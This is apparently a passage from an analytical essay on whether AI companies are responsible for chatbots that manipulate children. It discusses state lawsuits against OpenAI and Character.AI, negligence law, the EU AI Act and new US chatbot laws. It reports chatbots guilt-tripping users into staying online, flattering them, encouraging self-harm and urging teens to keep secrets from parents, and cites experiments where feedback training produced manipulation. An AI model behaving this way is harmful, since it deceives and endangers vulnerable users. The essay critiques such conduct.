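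One of Arizona's claims is that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing personal information with parents, authorities or friends, according to an AP report in Arab News, *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI*. If true, ChatGPT would be influencing the bond between parent and child, but that wouldn't show that anyone at OpenAI had planned it.

### Whether they foresaw it

Coleman's best evidence is about what Character.AI's founders knew before they started the company. Both had been principal engineers on LaMDA, a conversational model at Google. Coleman alleges that Google decided not to release LaMDA because of unresolved safety concerns, and that it had also held back De Freitas's earlier chatbot, Meena. He says that when the founders launched Character.AI in September 2022, they knew it could "exploit user trust and manipulate users" and hadn't finished the safety work they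 had endorsed in a research paper that February.

Some of the support for this comes from Shazeer himself, in an April 2023 interview. Asked why Google hadn't released LaMDA, he guessed that large companies worry about products "that can say anything", and said a startup could move faster. He wanted to "launch as fast as we can".

These remarks are good evidence that he knew the technology was risky in general. But he could know that a product able to say anything might insult a user, invent a drug dose or plead with her to stay, without foreseeing that longer chats would come partly from guilt. Any tests the company ran on why people stayed would be better evidence of that. The passages Reuters quotes from the unredacted filing are mostly harmful replies, some encouraging self-harm, and Reuters says it isn't clear how those chats came about.

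The eight states say the harms from ChatGPT were foreseeable too. Idaho's attorney general adds a commercial explanation in Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI*, saying that misplaced trust in the chatbot increased engagement, subscriptions and advertising income. Two other states go further. Florida sued in June, and its attorney general's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026) accuses OpenAI of "suppressing internal safety warnings". Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said when he sued in November that OpenAI "knows that ChatGPT is harming children".

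OpenAI told AFP that minors need significant protection and that it had put "industry-leading" safeguards in place (Khaleej Times, *Florida sues OpenAI, CEO Altman over ChatGPT 'endangering kids, deceiving parents'*, 2026). In its reply to Oregon, OpenAI defended its safety measures but didn't directly address the claim that it knowingly endangered children (Legal Reader, *Oregon Sues OpenAI for Endangering Child and Misleading Parents*).

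Some of OpenAI's staff objected to GPT-4o's flattery before the April 2025 release, which is independent evidence that the company foresaw the problem in that case. Companies will find it harder to claim ignorance about newer products, because anyone designing a companion app in 2026 could have read experiments in which a chatbot's pleading kept people online and training on user feedback produced manipulation.

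### Whether they failed to check

The evidence here is stronger, and some of it again comes from Shazeer. On a podcast in January 2023, he compared his company's work to chemistry in the days of alchemy and said the most fun part was to "throw something out there and let people use it however they want". Coleman calls the result an "uncontrolled experiment" on Kentucky's children.

Coleman alleges that until late 2025 the app accepted whatever birth date a user typed. In March 2025 a user wrote to its help centre about an aggressive chatbot that had told them to jump off a bridge, and got an automated reply promising to look into it. Coleman also notes that the company announced several safety changes on the day Garcia sued, including a notification after an hour's use. Such a notification is simple software, so its late arrival suggests that nobody had treated long sessions as a problem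 before, although companies often improve products after an accident and it would be perverse to punish them for it.

Character.AI told a reporter in January that it was reviewing Kentucky's allegations and had "invested significantly" in safety for under-18s. It said it had gone much further than the law required by ending open-ended chats for those users, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026). Coleman alleges in his complaint that children can still get in by giving a false birth date. Google, which licensed Character.AI's technology and rehired its founders in 2024, says it played no role in developing the products.

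OpenAI has admitted that it had no pre-release test for sycophancy when it shipped the GPT-4o update. It says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. AP notes that the eight states' allegations may all predate the version for teenagers that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, though the states say it is far from clear that the current version is any less dangerous.

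There is little public evidence that anyone at either company intended to manipulate users, and considerably more that both released chatbots without checking for manipulation. Most of the emails and test results that could show the companies foresaw it remain private.

### Responsibility for words nobody chose

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, think companies can't excuse themselves by saying that nobody controls every sentence a chatbot produces. Their title recalls Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, which people blamed for a series of suicides. They treat talking to a chatbot as engaging with a fictional character. They compare chatbots with novels and video games in terms of the creators' control, the fictional world, the kind of engagement each medium fosters and the structure of the experience.

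Some writers conclude that AI companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm, because the companies keep some control over the product after release and can monitor how people use it. Unlike Goethe, who could not revise sold copies of *The Sorrows of Young Werther* or see which readers were in despair, a chatbot company can change its chatbot's farewell messages for every user the same day and check its records to see who was using it late at night.

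The argument depends on that continuing control, so it applies less well to a developer whose model people download and run on their own computers. It also leaves open how closely companies should monitor conversations. Reading a teenager's confessions to check whether she is in danger would somewhat reduce her privacy. Checking a sample of farewells for guilt trips would intrude much less, and would have caught the good-night reply. Voinea and colleagues rely on a minimal account of moral responsibility, under which a company could be responsible for a harm without deserving as much blame as one that planned it.

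### Negligence and defective design

The law already holds people responsible for many things they didn't intend. Florida's ten counts against OpenAI, listed in PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, include fraudulent misrepresentation, negligence and strict liability for a defective design, none of which requires an intention to manipulate anyone. Fraudulent misrepresentation generally requires that a company knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was. Negligence requires only that the company took less care than a reasonable company would have. Strict liability applies if the product's design made it unreasonably dangerous, even if the company was careful.

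Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula in a 1947 case about a runaway barge. A defendant is careless if B < P × L, where B is the cost of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's bedtime pleading will seriously harm one in 100,000 of a company's 2 million teenage users, with a loss of $500,000 each. The expected loss is 20 × $500,000, or $10 million. If finding and removing such replies would cost $300,000, the company is careless not to do it, as long as a reasonable company would have foreseen the danger. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the formula shows why never having thought about the problem is no defense.

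A girl who stayed up another half hour because of the good-night reply would almost certainly lose a negligence claim, because courts don't compensate people for one late night. If similar replies kept her up for months and she became ill, she would have a better case, but she would have to prove the replies caused the illness. In a design-defect claim, her lawyers could point to "Good night, and good luck tomorrow" as a safer reply that would have cost almost nothing to implement.

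They would first have to show that a chatbot is a product. In Megan Garcia's case, federal judge Anne Conway ruled in May 2025 that Character.AI was a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it. The case settled before an appeals court could review the ruling. Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. Coleman argues that it doesn't apply because Character.AI's own system wrote the replies. That argument is harder to make when a user created the character, as with the jealous boyfriend, though the user didn't write the character's replies.

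A similar theory succeeded against social media companies in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. The plaintiff was a young woman who said that compulsive use of their platforms since childhood had damaged her mental health. Her lawyers attacked the design of the platforms rather than particular posts, partly to avoid Section 230. To find negligence, the jurors had to decide that the companies had failed to take reasonable care and that this had harmed her, but not that anyone had meant to manipulate her. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, and it wasn't about chatbots. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement that ended another trial over teenagers' social media addiction before a verdict.

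Consumer protection law lies somewhere between fraud and strict liability in how it treats intent. Kentucky's statute bans unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices in trade. According to Coleman's complaint, wilfulness matters for the civil penalty of up to $2,000 per violation, but not for an order to stop. When a chatbot character says "I'll be lonely", the statement is false, and a child might well believe it. The company's best defence would be its notice that everything a character says is fiction.

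### What the EU's AI Act bans

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Under Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system if four things are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. These have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
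3. People therefore take a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The words "or the effect" mean that a regulator needn't prove that anyone wanted to distort behaviour. The word "purposefully" seems to require intent after all, but the European Commission weakens that requirement in guidelines published in February 2025. It says that a system may use manipulative techniques without any human intending it to, for instance because it learned them from its training data or because they earned it good feedback. This is very close to the influence view, though the guidelines don't bind courts, and judges could decide that "purposefully" requires human intent.

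A lawyer for a fifteen-year-old might prefer Article 5(1)(b), which bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age. It has the same phrase about objective or effect but omits the word "purposefully". The good-night reply influences behaviour in the way both provisions describe, since it makes a girl stay when she had decided to go. But the harm must be significant, and losing half an hour's sleep isn't. The guidelines allow regulators to consider cumulative effects and the vulnerability of the people affected, so the harm could be significant if a chatbot did this every night to thousands of lonely children. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

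### American laws on chatbots and children

*States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (PYMNTS, 2026) described American states acting while federal legislation remained uncertain. California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. It requires operators to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal messages. If they know that a user is a minor, they must remind her at least every three hours that she isn't talking to a person and should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is more. Legislators removed a provision in an early draft that would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals, which slot machines use to keep gamblers playing. The law doesn't forbid the good-night reply, and the next reminder may come too late for a girl who stays for another half an hour before going to sleep.

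Washington State's HB 2225, passed in 2026, addresses manipulation much more directly. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The techniques it lists include simulating loneliness, guilt or distress when a user wants to end a conversation, and encouraging a child to keep things from her parents. The good-night reply closely matches the first.

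New York's law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bans certain chatbot outputs to minors from 1 January 2027. According to The Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), a chatbot may not present itself as capable of human emotions, make emotional appeals, flatter minors or encourage them to keep their conversations with it secret. The reply breaks at least two of these rules, and an investigator could establish this from a screenshot. El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* reports that the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and that companies must treat anyone they haven't confirmed to be an adult as a minor.

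The law's simplicity causes problems. The Indian Express points out in *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children* that the law doesn't define flattery or sycophancy, so it might cover a polite homework helper, as the early version of the GUARD Act might have. It also bars chatbots from using what a minor told them about her wellbeing more than 12 hours earlier. If she said last night that she was nervous about a chemistry test, the chatbot can't ask tonight whether she still is. The one ban that mentions engagement is oddly narrow. It covers only driving engagement in ways that override a system's safety guardrails, so it doesn't apply to guilt trips if the company never built a guardrail against them.

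In late 2026, CBN News' *Parents Should Warn Kids About Robot 'Stranger Danger' After Chatbot Suicide Coaching* reported that Congress had considered numerous chatbot bills and passed none. The GUARD Act was still a bill at the time. A Senate committee did advance four child-safety proposals, some of them about chatbots and addictive design. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reported that this set up a clash with a House package that several senators had called "toothless".

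As introduced, the GUARD Act treats intent in two ways. The ban on offering companions to minors applies regardless of what the company intends or what the chatbot says, so it would cover the good-night reply from a companion and any kinder reply too. A separate offence covers chatbots that solicit minors for sex or promote suicide, but only if the company knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it, which is roughly Baron's standard for manipulation. The good-night reply is far too mild to fall under this second offence.

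### A right not to be manipulated

In *Manipulation as Theft*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein says that people have a moral right not to be manipulated by officials or companies. He is more cautious about making it a legal right, because "manipulation" is vague and a general ban could cover far too much. He points out that lies as such aren't illegal, and neither is unkindness. He would start by prohibiting particular practices and explaining that they are wrong because they manipulate people, even when they don't amount to fraud.

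Sunstein compares the worst cases to theft, because a manipulator takes something without real consent. The comparison fits the good-night reply quite well, since it takes half an hour that the girl had meant to spend asleep. But theft requires intent. If training had produced the reply and nobody at the company had noticed, the company would be more like someone who takes another person's umbrella by mistake. Sunstein's practical proposal avoids this problem because a ban on a named practice needn't mention motives. Feigning hurt when a user says good night is as easy to name as a hidden fee.
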